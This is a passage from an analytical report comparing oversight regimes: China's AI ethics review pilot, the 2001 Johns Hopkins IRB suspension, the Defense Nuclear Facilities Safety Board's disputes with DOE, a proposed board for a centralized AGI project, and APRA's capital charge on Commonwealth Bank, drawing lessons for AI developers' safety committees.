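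A government pilot that was supposed to produce more experience ran from 1 June to 30 November 2026 in regions that host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) and SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that provincial authorities had to conduct at least three expert re-reviews. Such a low target, two and a half years after re-review became compulsory, suggests officials had little experience of applying it to AI.

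The pilot cities must submit summary reports, and the best-performing regions receive publicity and preferential funding. If the reports only count meetings, a region could do well by holding three easy re-reviews. The reports would be much more useful if they included how many projects changed after the experts asked questions and whether any company withdrew an application.

Chinese scholars have written more about the design of the system than about its results. 周, 孙 and 周 (2024), in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, welcomed expert re-review as a new way to handle higher-risk research. Liu Jurong, an ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, was more critical. In comments published by 张 (2026), in *AI与伦理*, he said existing committees vary in their ability to review projects and warned researchers against complying only in form. He was talking about medicine, where ethics committees have existed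 for longer. The newer committees at AI companies may well have the same problem, but his comments do not show that they rubber-stamp projects.

### Political control and commercial bias

Supporters of outside review argue that a company's own committee will tend to favour the company's products. *GT Voice*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, warns that systems designed only for efficiency or profit become riskier as the technology advances. A panel of outsiders with no stake in the project is a reasonable remedy, and the ban on experts reviewing decisions by their own committees improves it. For software that drives cars or recommends medical treatment, the experts would mostly ask what a safety regulator in any country would ask.

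The public-opinion category is more troubling. CSET summarises the draft as requiring committees to confirm that a technology does not undermine "the Communist Party-led social order", though the draft itself uses the vaguer term "public order". But the government picks the experts on the panel, and they judge whether the committee complied with Chinese law, which restricts political speech. They could reject an application because people might use it to organise a protest, and call that an ethical risk. They have to declare personal interests, but this does not protect them from political pressure.

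Political influence could also make the experts too lenient. Under the 2023 measures, they must take account of "the requirements of technology development" and China's scientific situation, and the ministry in charge of AI ethics also promotes the AI industry. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) quotes Liang Zheng, a Tsinghua University professor who wants regulation that encourages innovation and accepts failure. A panel with that attitude might be strict about political content but relaxed about a technical danger in a product the government wants to succeed.

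The text of the rules therefore gives good reason to worry about political control, at least over systems that influence opinion. The safety benefits are plausible but untested. Published opinions would help settle this, because readers could see whether the experts had objected to a faulty emergency plan or to what users might say. The 2023 measures require reviewers to publish their procedures but do not require them to publish their decisions.

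## The suspension of research at Johns Hopkins in 2001

AI companies' ethics committees in China resemble an older American institution, the institutional review board (IRB). Universities and hospitals set up IRBs internally, and the boards must approve research on people before it starts. In July 2001 a federal office suspended federally funded research at the Johns Hopkins medical school and six affiliated institutions, after a healthy volunteer died in a study that a Hopkins board had approved. Three days later the office let some studies resume and told the boards to discuss the rest at proper meetings. The boards then met much more often and kept far fuller minutes, but some of the decisions in those minutes were careless.

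### Review boards and the federal assurance

An IRB has at least five members from varied backgrounds. For a full review, a majority must attend, including someone who is not a scientist. In an expedited review, the chair or an experienced member can handle some low-risk studies and minor changes alone. University officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has refused (OHRP 2009). This gives an IRB a firmer power to refuse than most AI safety committees have.

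The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) is part of the Department of Health and Human Services. An institution that wants federal money for research on people must give the office an "assurance", a written commitment to follow the rules. If OHRP suspends the assurance, the federally funded research must stop. By 2001, OHRP and its predecessor had restricted or suspended assurances at nearly a dozen academic institutions, according to the National Academies' *Preserving Public Trust* (2001). Hopkins therefore had good reason to believe the office would use its power.

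### Ellen Roche's death

Ellen Roche, a 24-year-old Hopkins employee, volunteered for a study of how deep breaths relax the airways. In early May 2001 she inhaled the chemical hexamethonium. She developed a cough, entered intensive care on 9 May and died on 2 June, The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2002) reported. She was the third person in the study to inhale it. The first had a cough, breathlessness and reduced lung function for eight days, but the researchers gave the chemical to others before those symptoms had gone and before telling the board.

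The board at the Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center had approved the study without knowing enough about the drug, hexamethonium. In its determination letter of 19 July, OHRP (2001) found that neither the board nor the researchers had obtained published evidence linking the drug to lung damage, although a routine database search would have found it. The consent form called the chemical a "medication", and the board did not know that the supplier had labelled it for laboratory use only. Hopkins's own investigation concluded that the board had lacked adequate evidence of safety and should not have approved the form.

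### Approval without discussion

OHRP's inspectors spent three days at Hopkins in July. They interviewed the three board chairs and 21 members, examined files for more than 60 studies, and listened to recordings of two recent meetings. They found that most studies needing full review were "neither individually presented nor discussed" at any board meeting. The same was true of nearly all continuing reviews, the checks boards must make at least once a year on research they have already approved.

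Small executive subcommittees did the substantive review. Food and Drug Administration inspectors described full boards approving batches of studies in a single vote after a subcommittee had cleared them (FDA, 2001). One member had asked in writing why a cancer study should start before the results of a related trial were known, but the inspectors found no record that anyone had sent the question to the researcher. Members could evidently raise doubts, but the procedure did not ensure that anyone answered them.

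The medical school's boards also had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings. The minutes that existed often did not explain why a board had asked for changes. In some cases, they did not show that the full board ever dealt with concerns a subcommittee had left unresolved.

Hopkins disputed the findings about discussion, arguing that the subcommittees sorted through each study beforehand and had already identified and documented the important issues when the board met. This is a defensible way to run an overloaded committee. OHRP replied that it did not object to subcommittees as such, but that its inspectors had unanimously found that Hopkins used them to pre-empt the full boards. OHRP also praised the members' dedication and thought the medical school had too much research for two boards.

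OHRP had first tried advice, writing to Hopkins in October 2000 that continuing review must be "substantive and meaningful". Hopkins answered in December. By the following July, OHRP had still not responded, though it later acknowledged that the answer appeared to show deficiencies in continuing review. The advice had not fixed the boards, even though OHRP could credibly enforce it, but OHRP had not followed it up either. A quicker response might not have saved Roche, since the fatal mistake in her case came at the initial approval.

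### Three days of suspension and a conditional return

The suspension took effect on 19 July. Researchers could not enrol new participants without special permission, and could continue with existing participants only if that was in the participants' best interests. California Healthline reported in *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research* that the suspension stopped about 2,400 studies with at least 15,000 participants, and that the medical school received $277 million a year in federal funding for human research. Bren (2001) reported in the FDA's magazine that Hopkins also agreed to suspend studies that had no federal funding.

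Hopkins submitted a plan on Saturday, and OHRP (2001) accepted it on Sunday, subject to these conditions:

- Studies eligible for expedited review could resume if a board had properly approved them.
- Other studies could resume if a full board had approved them at a meeting within the past year, and the minutes documented an individual review and vote.
- All remaining studies had to wait until a board reviewed and approved them at a meeting.
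- Hopkins had to carry out its corrective plan, which included a third board for the medical campus and training for all board members and staff. It also had to train its researchers.
- Hopkins had to send monthly progress reports, with minutes of new meetings and the missing minutes going back to October 2000.

About 750 studies could restart at once, and roughly 1,650 had to wait. Under the condition about minutes, a study could not resume without a record of the board's discussion of it, even if the members had considered it carefully.

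OHRP insisted on more boards and more chairs but let Hopkins choose the people. It did not remove or appoint any members, or approve studies in the boards' place. A suspension stops research but leaves the committee to judge it, so the same people who had approved studies in batches now had to decide which ones could restart. The suspension mainly put pressure on researchers and university leaders, who had good reason to give the boards more staff.

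### More meetings and fuller minutes

The medical school's boards held 21 meetings in the nine months before the inspection. Hopkins boards met on at least eight days between 21 and 31 July. OHRP read the minutes from that summer, some of which were verbatim transcripts, and sent its comments on 3 October (OHRP, 2001). It thought the minutes generally met the legal standard, although some recorded votes only as "unanimous" instead of counting them.

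Recorded reasons, one of the four signs of deliberation, had clearly improved, but the evidence on adequate information is much worse. At one meeting, a researcher told the board, "you don't have the whole protocol" (the full plan of the study), and the board approved the study anyway. At another, a researcher who was not a member added a study to the end of the agenda and acted as the main reviewer himself. The board approved that study even though apparently no member had seen the documents.

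Members voiced some dissent, but OHRP was concerned that the chair dominated many discussions and discouraged others from raising important issues. One board approved cancer trials with no cancer specialist present, even though the chair said, "I wish we had an oncologist here." Chairs also repeatedly concluded that a study's design must be sound because another body, such as the National Institutes of Health, had reviewed the science.

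Evidence that the outcome could have changed is the hardest to find. One member thought a consent form was inaccurate but said it was "not worth holding up the study to fix it". In late July a board reviewed the consent form for a hormone study and required no revisions. No one revised it until OHRP wrote in August that it had serious gaps. The board had read the form at a proper meeting, as the regulator wanted, but still missed problems that OHRP considered fundamental.

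The suspension may have contributed to this. With more than a thousand studies waiting, every day spent on one consent form delayed other researchers, some of whom had patients to enrol. A regulator that stops all work until a committee approves it gives the committee a strong reason to approve quickly. OHRP could have reduced that pressure by restarting the riskiest studies last or limiting how many a board reviewed at each meeting.

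Still, some boards did better than others. OHRP commended the Bayview board, which had approved Roche's study, for the quality of its reviews after the suspension, despite a few lapses over missing or unread documents. OHRP did not explain why this board did better. Bayview may have had fewer studies to review, or the death may have affected its members more directly.

OHRP lifted the remaining restriction in August 2002, after a second visit (OHRP 2002). By then the medical school had four boards instead of two, more staff and new procedures, and each board oversaw far fewer studies. OHRP judged that board members knew more about ethics and the rules. These are good reasons to expect better decisions, but OHRP did not report how many studies the boards had refused or changed, or whether fewer participants came to harm.

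That gap is common in research oversight. A presentation from HCCA, an association for health care compliance staff, quotes the US Government Accountability Office's finding that IRBs were difficult to evaluate, partly because of "the absence of validated measures". One option it lists is to give boards mock studies. A mock study with a hidden flaw, such as a drug known to damage the lungs, would test a board much more directly than reading its minutes.

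### Boards that changed after a letter

Columbia University had a similar problem with continuing review, which OHRP handled by letter without suspending any research. Columbia's minutes usually recorded that nobody had a comment or question about any of the studies up for renewal, and that all 13 members had voted to renew them. OHRP raised this in April 2002. Columbia then assigned each study to a reviewer with relevant expertise, sent the papers to every member beforehand and started voting on each study separately. It also planned a third board. OHRP closed the case on 27 June, about nine weeks after its letter (OHRP 2002).

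Columbia made many of the same procedural changes as Hopkins with much less disruption, but it did so less than a year after the Hopkins suspension, which its officials almost certainly knew about. Its quick response is therefore consistent with the view that advice works better when the regulator can also take severe action. Columbia may also have found it easier to fix the problem calmly because it was not dealing with a death. OHRP relied on Columbia's account of its new procedures, so the case is no better than Hopkins as evidence that decisions improved.

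OHRP (2001) called the members of the review board at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis highly competent and the board's reviews substantive. But 17 participants in gene therapy studies had received cells modified with a virus from an untested stock, and the lead researcher sent the board progress reports and amendments that did not mention this. In a letter of 13 July 2001, OHRP gave the hospital until 10 August to submit a better plan for reporting such problems, and warned that failure to do so could lead to further restriction or suspension.

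OHRP suspended research at Johns Hopkins six days later. St. Jude sent its last report the day before the deadline, and OHRP (2001) closed the case on 22 August and lifted an existing restriction. This looks like the enforcement pyramid working as Ayres and Braithwaite intended, though St. Jude might have met the deadline anyway.

Letters did not always produce lasting change. OHRP wrote to Howard University in 2010 about a board that had missed annual reviews and approved studies with substantive questions still unanswered. Inspectors returned in 2013 and again found lapsed annual reviews and studies approved with too little information. In a 2015 letter published by HHS, OHRP accepted a new set of checklists, forms and reminders, and planned another visit within two years.

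Follow-up can also be very slow. OHRP inspected Vanderbilt University Medical Center in June 2019 but did not issue its findings until January 2024, when it apologised for the delay (OHRP, 2024). A board has less reason to fear escalation if the regulator takes four and a half years to reach a conclusion.

### Whether enforcement made boards defensive

A board reviews defensively when it asks for changes or paperwork to protect the institution from the regulator, whether or not these help participants. OHRP's use of the Hopkins minutes could have encouraged this. The minutes were verbatim transcripts that included unguarded remarks, and OHRP quoted those remarks in a letter to the university as evidence of bad review. Members who saw the letter had a reason to speak more carefully at the next meeting. OHRP also suggested that Hopkins consider alternatives to verbatim transcripts.

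Researchers have mostly studied defensiveness by asking people about it. Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist at Columbia, interviewed 46 IRB chairs, administrators and members for *The Ethics Police?* (2015), and some gave fear of federal audits as a reason for strictness. In *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023), the physician Simon Whitney goes further and argues that the federal shutdowns around the turn of the century led boards to put protecting their institutions first. Both accounts are plausible, but neither compares boards that faced the threat with similar boards that did not.

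It is difficult to blame the Hopkins suspension in particular, because OHRP's predecessor had begun shutting down research at other institutions in the late 1990s, which gave boards reasons to worry before Roche died. Boards were also overworked. *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials* (2002) cites a finding by the HHS inspector general that they had to review "too much, too quickly, with too little expertise". It also describes members as disillusioned, partly by public criticism. A tired board might insist on standard forms to save time, and to an outsider this would look much like fear of the regulator.

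A later dispute at Hopkins counts somewhat against the defensive explanation. Peter Pronovost, a Hopkins doctor, planned to submit a study of safety improvements in Michigan hospitals for expedited review. The board told him the study was quality improvement and exempt from review, he said in Relias Media's *Fallout from controversial OHRP decision regarding IC may confuse PIs, IRBs*. A board mainly concerned with protecting itself would probably have reviewed the study anyway. OHRP later intervened after a complaint, and in February 2008 it told the Michigan hospitals that they could continue without IRB approval because the work no longer counted as research on people, according to Relias Media's *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded*. By then, though, other boards had seen Hopkins get into trouble for reviewing too little, and no board had got into trouble for excessive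 review.

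## The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) is a small federal agency that Congress created in 1988 to advise the Department of Energy (DOE) on safety at the sites where the United States makes nuclear weapons and stores the waste. The Secretary of Energy must respond to the Board's recommendations but can reject them. Unlike OHRP, which could stop a university's research if the university's review board ignored advice, the DNFSB cannot stop the work it advises on.

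For about thirty years the Department of Energy (DOE) formally rejected almost none of the Board's recommendations. This is limited evidence of the Board's influence, because the Secretary of Energy can accept a recommendation and then carry it out slowly or not at all. By 2026 DOE was also withholding information from the Board, which had too few members left to issue recommendations.

### What the Secretary has to answer

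The Board should have five members, all nuclear safety experts, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. No more than three can belong to the same party, and none can work for DOE or its contractors. DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023) describes the Secretary of Energy as both "operator and regulator" of the defense nuclear facilities, which is roughly the position of an AI developer that reviews its own models.

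The Board can station inspectors at the sites, hold hearings, issue subpoenas and set reporting requirements that bind the Secretary. But it has no power over the work itself, and nothing it does or fails to do may delay construction of a new DOE facility.

The table follows a recommendation through the procedure in the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023).

| Step | What happens | Time limit |
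|---|---|---|
| Draft | The Board sends the Secretary a draft with its evidence, and he can comment | 30 days for comments, unless the Board allows more |
| Response | The Board publishes the final version, and the Secretary accepts or rejects all or part of it in writing | 45 days after publication; the Board can add up to 45 |
| Second refusal | If the Board repeats or revises a rejected recommendation, the Secretary makes a final decision and sends his reasons to Congress | 30 days |
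| Implementation plan | The Secretary explains how DOE will carry out whatever he accepted | 90 days after the final decision; he can take 45 more if he explains why |
| Implementation | DOE finishes the work, or the Secretary tells Congress why it is late | One year after the plan |

If the Secretary decides that the work the Board recommends is unaffordable or would interfere with weapons production, he must report this to the President and Congress. The Board follows a faster process for an "imminent or severe threat". It skips the draft and sends its recommendation to both the President and the Secretary, and the President decides whether to accept it.

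Congress added the draft stage in 2013. It gives DOE a chance to correct mistakes before the public sees them, but also to talk the Board out of a recommendation. The count of acceptances and rejections therefore omits some of the Board's influence and some of DOE's influence over the Board.

### Why accepting can be easier than refusing

A Secretary of Energy who rejects a recommendation has to defend the decision in public. If the Board repeats the recommendation and the Secretary still refuses, he has to explain why to Congress, which controls his budget. If an accident followed, a congressional committee would have his reasons in writing. The procedure doesn't let anyone take over the Secretary's job, but in an urgent case the Board can take the decision to the President.

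Accepting a recommendation is much easier at first than rejecting it. The Secretary must send the Board a plan within about three months and must explain any delay in the work to Congress. A Secretary who thought a recommendation was a waste of money could accept it, write a plan and give the work a low priority. The procedure could therefore produce a very high acceptance rate even if the Board's arguments persuaded nobody.

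DOE rejected Recommendation 2019-2, which concerned facilities at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. A serious accident there, such as a fire after an earthquake, could expose nearby workers to tritium. AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, an undated profile, claims that DOE has never formally rejected a recommendation, which is no longer true.

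After DOE rejected its advice, the Board used its binding power over reporting in October 2023 to request a yearly account of DOE's progress in upgrading the safety systems at the same facilities. DOE was evidently doing some of the recommended work anyway.

DOE accepted at least part of Recommendation 2020-1, on its basic nuclear safety requirements, and wrote an implementation plan. In a letter of 29 April 2026, DNFSB (2026) listed commitments from that plan among the items DOE had not delivered. DOE rejected Recommendation 2019-2 but may have done more about it than about 2020-1. It would therefore be more useful to count the safety changes DOE completed, and record how long each took, than to count the recommendations it accepted, though some of those changes might have happened without the Board.

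### A recommendation about speaking up

In 2011 the Board issued a recommendation on employees' freedom to voice dissent, one of the four signs of deliberation. The recommendation concerned a plant under construction at Hanford, in Washington state, that would turn radioactive waste into glass. Walter Tamosaitis, a senior engineer for a contractor, lost his role on the project in July 2010 after he raised technical concerns, and he wrote to the Board. Its investigators interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages of documents. They concluded that managers at DOE and its contractors discouraged people from reporting safety problems.

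The Board issued Recommendation 2011-1 on 9 June 2011. It asked Energy Secretary Steven Chu to take charge of fixing the safety culture at the plant and to find out whether other sites had the same problem. Chu accepted the recommendation three weeks later, well within the deadline, but disputed some of the findings because DOE's own safety office had visited in 2010 and reached a much more favourable conclusion. DOE sent its implementation plan at the end of December.

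The safety office then did a second review and reported in January 2012 that many employees were unwilling to challenge management decisions openly, which was close to what the Board had found. This is better evidence of the Board's influence than Chu's quick acceptance, because DOE's own reviewers had changed their assessment. The Board may not deserve all the credit, since the engineer's case had also attracted lawsuits and press attention.

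Changing how people behaved took much longer. A follow-up review in 2014, three years after the recommendation, still found employees who were reluctant to raise concerns and some who feared retaliation. Even if a Secretary accepts advice about safety culture within three weeks, getting thousands of people to trust their managers can take years. Slow implementation is therefore not always a sign of bad faith, though it is more suspicious if DOE fails to hand over a document it has already finished.

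### Order 140.1

The Board cannot give useful advice about hazards it does not know about. In May 2018 DOE issued Order 140.1, which let officials withhold drafts and internal deliberations from the Board and reduced its access to facilities that DOE had classed as less hazardous. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that DOE had wrongly claimed the right to decide what access the Board should have.

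Congress overruled DOE in December 2019. It changed the Board's legal right to "ready access" to sites, people and information into a right to "prompt and unfettered access", and applied it to facilities in every hazard category. Congress also barred the Board from publishing protected information about deliberations, which makes sense only if the Board is entitled to receive that information. DOE replaced the order with a new version, and in February 2022 the two agencies signed an agreement on how to work together.

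The Board won this dispute because Congress changed the law, not through any power of its own, and the change came about nineteen months after the order. An AI regulator that had to wait that long for information could miss several generations of models.

### The access dispute of 2026

The dispute returned four years after that agreement. The Board reported no denials of access for the first half of 2025 (DNFSB, 2025), and by January 2026 it was complaining only of delays. On 10 March, two senior DOE officials sent field offices a memorandum on dealing with the Board. Staff who thought a request might fall outside the Board's authority were to withhold the information and refer the matter to headquarters. Staff were not to share draft safety standards at all.

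The Board's 10 July report to Congress lists eight explicit denials in six months, some based on the memorandum (DNFSB, 2026). DOE removed the Board's staff from a regular safety call between weapons sites. It also refused to provide the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, saying the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes". The Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, reports that the Board's staff consider the new denials worse than those of 2018.

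The Board seems to have the better reading of the law on access. The law gives it whatever access "the Board considers necessary", including to information about weapons that it needs for its work, and Congress had already rejected DOE's position on deliberative documents. DOE does have a reasonable argument on some points. The Board advises on defence nuclear facilities, not on everything at a weapons site, and the law excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from its functions. Officials may also discuss a draft more frankly without outsiders present.

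An unresolved dispute over jurisdiction can also stop a review. The Board's staff were examining electrical testers at Pantex because a fault in one could send stray current into a nuclear explosive. On 11 March DOE paused its cooperation while it considered whether the subject was within the Board's authority. Four months later DOE had not answered.

DOE also ignored binding requirements. By July it had answered three of the Board's reporting requirements and met none of the outstanding commitments in its implementation plans. This report treats the reporting requirements as orders, but the Board cannot penalize the Secretary for disobeying one. It could try a subpoena, though there are serious legal doubts about whether one federal agency can take another to court. A regulator could more easily sue a private AI developer, so a duty to respond might work better for AI developers than it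 has for DOE.

Publicity, the Board's other main source of pressure, has weakened too. The Board stopped posting many of its routine site reports while it worked with DOE to check documents for sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. On 13 August DOE announced that it had revised 46 directives and cancelled four others. A month earlier, the Board had told Congress that it could not see large numbers of draft directives. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter in which lawmakers asked DOE's inspector general to investigate the changes. Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site later that month.

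### A board with one member

The Board needs three members for a quorum. It had only two by July 2025, and the acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left on 18 October when his second term ended. His departure left Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, as the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). A member whose term has ended can stay on if the Board would otherwise lose its quorum, but Summers could not because the Board had already lost it.

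Congress allowed the chair to issue recommendations for up to a year without a quorum if another member agrees. Lee has been the only member since October 2025, and the year had run out by July 2026 at the latest. She can still write letters and report to Congress, and the staff can continue their reviews, but the Board cannot start the procedure that obliges the Secretary to respond. Some DOE officials have claimed that the lack of a quorum excuses them from answering earlier requests. The Board replied that DOE's duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum.

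The President can therefore disable the Board by leaving its seats empty. The law requires him to nominate a replacement within 180 days of the end of a member's term or explain the delay to the Senate Armed Services Committee, but nobody can force him to nominate anyone. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) blames the White House for the vacancies, while nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026) blames recent administrations of both parties. The second explanation suggests neglect as much as hostility.

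### The proposal for a centralised AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, borrows the Board's membership rules but not its advisory role. She considers what would happen if the US government took control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks, and centralized the work in a single project. She proposes ways to make such a project safer but does not argue for creating one.

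One of these is a civilian board of technical experts, chosen much as the President and Senate choose members of the DNFSB. Finding qualified members would be harder than in nuclear safety, because AI researchers disagree about who counts as an expert on catastrophic risk. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against relying on machine learning publications to identify experts, since many researchers in the field know little about such risks.

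Her board would have to approve any large training run that reaches a new threshold of computing power, and any use of new models for specified research inside the project. The technical team would first present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. Consequential decisions, such as resuming training after a pause, would need a supermajority. Congress would put these powers into law. She thinks the closest precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets binding rules for civilian reactors.

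If the board had these powers, the project's leaders could not accept its advice and then put off acting on it. DOE can carry on when the DNFSB lacks a quorum, but an AGI project whose board lacked one would have to stop at the next checkpoint if the law required a board vote there. A President in a hurry would then have a strong reason to fill the seats, though perhaps with people who would approve quickly.

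The board would still depend on the project for information. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving it the same access to data centres, documents and staff that on-site contractors have. DOE's repeated disputes with the DNFSB suggest that Congress should also name someone outside the project to settle disagreements about access, with a deadline before the next training run.

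## Bank supervisors and the boards of Commonwealth Bank and Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervisors write to boards of directors about weaknesses they want fixed, much as the DNFSB writes to the Secretary of Energy. If a board does nothing, supervisors have far more power to respond than the DNFSB does. They can restrict the bank's business, remove directors and close a failing bank.

In 2018 Australia's banking regulator made Commonwealth Bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital until it improved how its directors and executives handled risk. The bank took more than four years to get the whole requirement lifted, and by then an outside reviewer had found that its senior people challenged each other much more. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors in the United States also had strong powers and knew about its mismanagement, but they did not push hard enough for changes before the bank failed in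 March 2023.

### From a finding to a takeover

Examiners review a bank's records, interview its managers and write up each weakness as a finding. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, calls its ordinary findings "matters requiring attention" and its urgent ones "matters requiring immediate attention". The bank has to respond with a plan and a timetable. A finding is stronger than a recommendation but weaker than an order. The bank cannot simply decline it, but the supervisor has to take a further step before it can punish the bank for failing to act.

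That step might be a lower rating, a limit on growth, a fine or a formal order. In the most severe cases, American regulators can close a failing bank, and Australian regulators can appoint someone to run one. A nearly insolvent bank should take the threat of a takeover seriously, but a profitable bank whose directors rarely ask hard questions has much less reason to, unless supervisors can also impose milder sanctions.

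American supervisors also keep their findings confidential. Shareholders and customers normally do not learn that examiners have criticised a board, so supervisors cannot rely on public embarrassment as an easy sanction.

### The audit reports that directors did not read

Commonwealth Bank is Australia's largest bank. In 2017 AUSTRAC, the agency that enforces the country's money laundering laws, sued it for repeatedly breaching them. The bank had already been through several scandals, including one over an outdated definition of a heart attack in its insurance policies. On 28 August the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, announced an inquiry into the bank's governance, culture and accountability.

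APRA appointed a three-person panel, whose staff interviewed directors and employees, read board and committee minutes, and surveyed the bank's employees. The panel's report, *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018), concluded that years of financial success had made the bank complacent. Its leaders managed financial risks well but paid too little attention to others, such as failed controls, breaches of the law and mistreatment of customers.

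At Commonwealth Bank, the clearest problem was in the board's audit committee. Internal auditors issued reports with a red rating, their most serious, on the bank's anti-money-laundering controls in 2013, 2015 and 2016. The 2016 report listed significant problems from the first two that the bank had still not fixed. Committee members did not routinely receive these reports, and hardly anyone except the chair asked for them, so they relied on a summary from the auditors. The committee did not normally require the managers responsible for the problems to appear before it, and it did not track how often those managers had extended their deadlines.

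For years, these directors did roughly what the imagined safety committee did when it approved a launch without reading the report. Yet directors and senior managers told the panel that the bank's governance was very effective, and some described the audit committee as "slick" and "world class".

The chair of the board's risk committee and the bank's chief risk officer were respected experts who worked closely together. Other participants came to think that the real discussion had taken place before the official meeting. Both men were strongest on financial risk, so the committee most needed other people to ask about non-financial risks, but it was least likely to hear those questions. Some of the committee's members could not remember receiving the red reports on money laundering, even though the two committees shared members to keep each other informed.

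Below the board, an executive committee met every week but could only advise the chief executive. Its members each ran a part of the business and were reluctant to criticise the others' parts. They did disagree about a credit card insurance product. A review had noted problems with it in 2013, and internal auditors found in 2015 that staff were mis-selling it, but the bank did not announce that it would withdraw the product until March 2018. Laker and colleagues attributed the delay to disagreements among the executives that the committee had no authority to settle.

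The panel also thought risk staff had found it harder to be heard because these risks had not yet caused a large loss. Executives at an AI developer whose models have never caused a disaster could be falsely reassured in the same way.

APRA had tried ordinary supervision first. In December 2015 it reported several gaps in the bank's controls and little sign that risk staff were challenging the business. In response, the board began to receive regular updates on long-standing problems, including some open since 2013. Even so, the panel found many of the same weaknesses more than two years later.

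### The A$1 billion charge

APRA published the panel's report on 1 May 2018. Many of its 35 recommendations were about procedure. For example, the panel recommended that the audit committee deal directly with the managers responsible for serious problems. It also recommended that the chief executive ensure "constructive challenge and debate" in the executive committee, which is much harder to check.

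The bank promised to carry out all 35 in an enforceable undertaking, a written commitment that a court can enforce. APRA's *Enforceable Undertaking* (2018) cites section 18A of the Banking Act, which lets the regulator accept such a commitment but not impose one. The bank formally volunteered, although after the inquiry it probably had little choice. It agreed to these main terms, according to Commonwealth Bank of Australia's *CBA to implement all recommendations of APRA's Prudential Inquiry* (2018):

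- It would agree a plan with APRA within 60 days, with a timetable and executives accountable for each action.
- It would appoint an independent reviewer, subject to APRA's approval, to report to APRA every three months.
- It would tell APRA how the inquiry's findings had affected the pay of current and former executives.
- It would give the plan significant weight when assessing the performance of senior executives.

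The bank soon tied 20% to 30% of the performance measures for general managers and more senior staff to the plan, according to Banking Day's *CBA's governance and culture plan gets early tick*. This gave managers who had freely extended their deadlines a personal reason to meet them.

APRA also raised the bank's capital requirement. Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mostly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses. Supervisors compare it with the bank's assets after weighting them for risk. APRA added A$1 billion to the capital that the bank needed for operational risk, and the rules convert this into risk-weighted assets by multiplying it by 12.5. The bank's capital of A$45.9 billion stayed the same, but its risk-weighted assets rose from A$440.8 billion to A$453.3 billion:

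45.9 / 440.8 = 10.4%

45.9 / 453.3 = 10.1%

To restore its old ratio, the bank would have needed about A$1.3 billion more capital. Unlike a fine, this left the money with the bank, but the bank could not use it to support new loans or pay it out to shareholders. If tying up the capital cost 5% a year, the bank would have lost about A$65 million annually, which is little for a bank of that size. Executives may have cared more about their pay, or about the regulator's public statement that they had not yet fixed the problem.

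The charge already applied, so the board did not have to guess whether the regulator would act, as it would with a threatened takeover. APRA (2018) said the charge would continue until the bank had addressed the recommendations to APRA's satisfaction, so any delay by the bank would prolong it.

### Four years to remove the charge

APRA approved the bank's plan in June 2018. Two years later the bank had passed around two-thirds of the plan's milestones, though Banking Day reported that its greatest hurdles were still ahead. In November 2020 APRA halved the charge after some checks of its own, and said the other half would stay until the bank had finished the plan and APRA had tested whether the improvements would last (APRA, 2020).

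In September 2021, the reviewer assessed every one of the bank's milestones as complete and effective. APRA still kept the undertaking and the remaining A$500 million of the charge in place for another year while it and the reviewer monitored the results, as Commonwealth Bank of Australia (2021) acknowledged. APRA (2022) removed the rest of the charge on 30 September 2022, four years and five months after announcing it.

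That last year was a sensible precaution. Unlike OHRP at Howard University, APRA kept its leverage until it had seen whether the bank maintained its new habits after the plan ended.

### Whether the directors talked differently

The reviewer, the consultancy Promontory Australia, recognised that a board could complete every action without any increase in disagreement. It wrote in its final report, *Independent Review of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's Remedial Action Plan* (2021), that closing all the actions was necessary but "not by itself sufficient". It assessed whether the bank had done the work and whether each completed recommendation had been effective.

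The evidence that directors were better informed is strong. By the time the inquiry reported, they had started to receive full copies of the red audit reports, the audit and risk committees were meeting for longer, and the board had replaced some routine updates with detailed discussions of particular risks. An outsider can check these changes from agendas and papers.

The main evidence on dissent is Promontory's judgement, after three years of reviewing the bank, that challenge had become "a consistent and powerful component" of senior discussions about non-financial risk. The bank appointed Promontory, which could have made the reviewer lenient, but APRA had to approve the choice and did its own validation. Promontory also criticised the bank, writing that some of its results had "just passed" and that there was not yet a full cycle of evidence for certain recommendations. When Commonwealth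 Bank of Australia (2022) announced the end of the charge, it quoted Promontory's praise for challenge in meetings but not the comment that some results had "just passed".

When announcing these results, neither APRA nor the bank reported how many proposals the board had rejected or changed after a challenge. The withdrawal of the credit card insurance can't be counted as an example of a changed decision, because the bank announced it before the undertaking began. The public evidence that senior people argued more is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they made different decisions.

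### Silicon Valley Bank's unfinished findings

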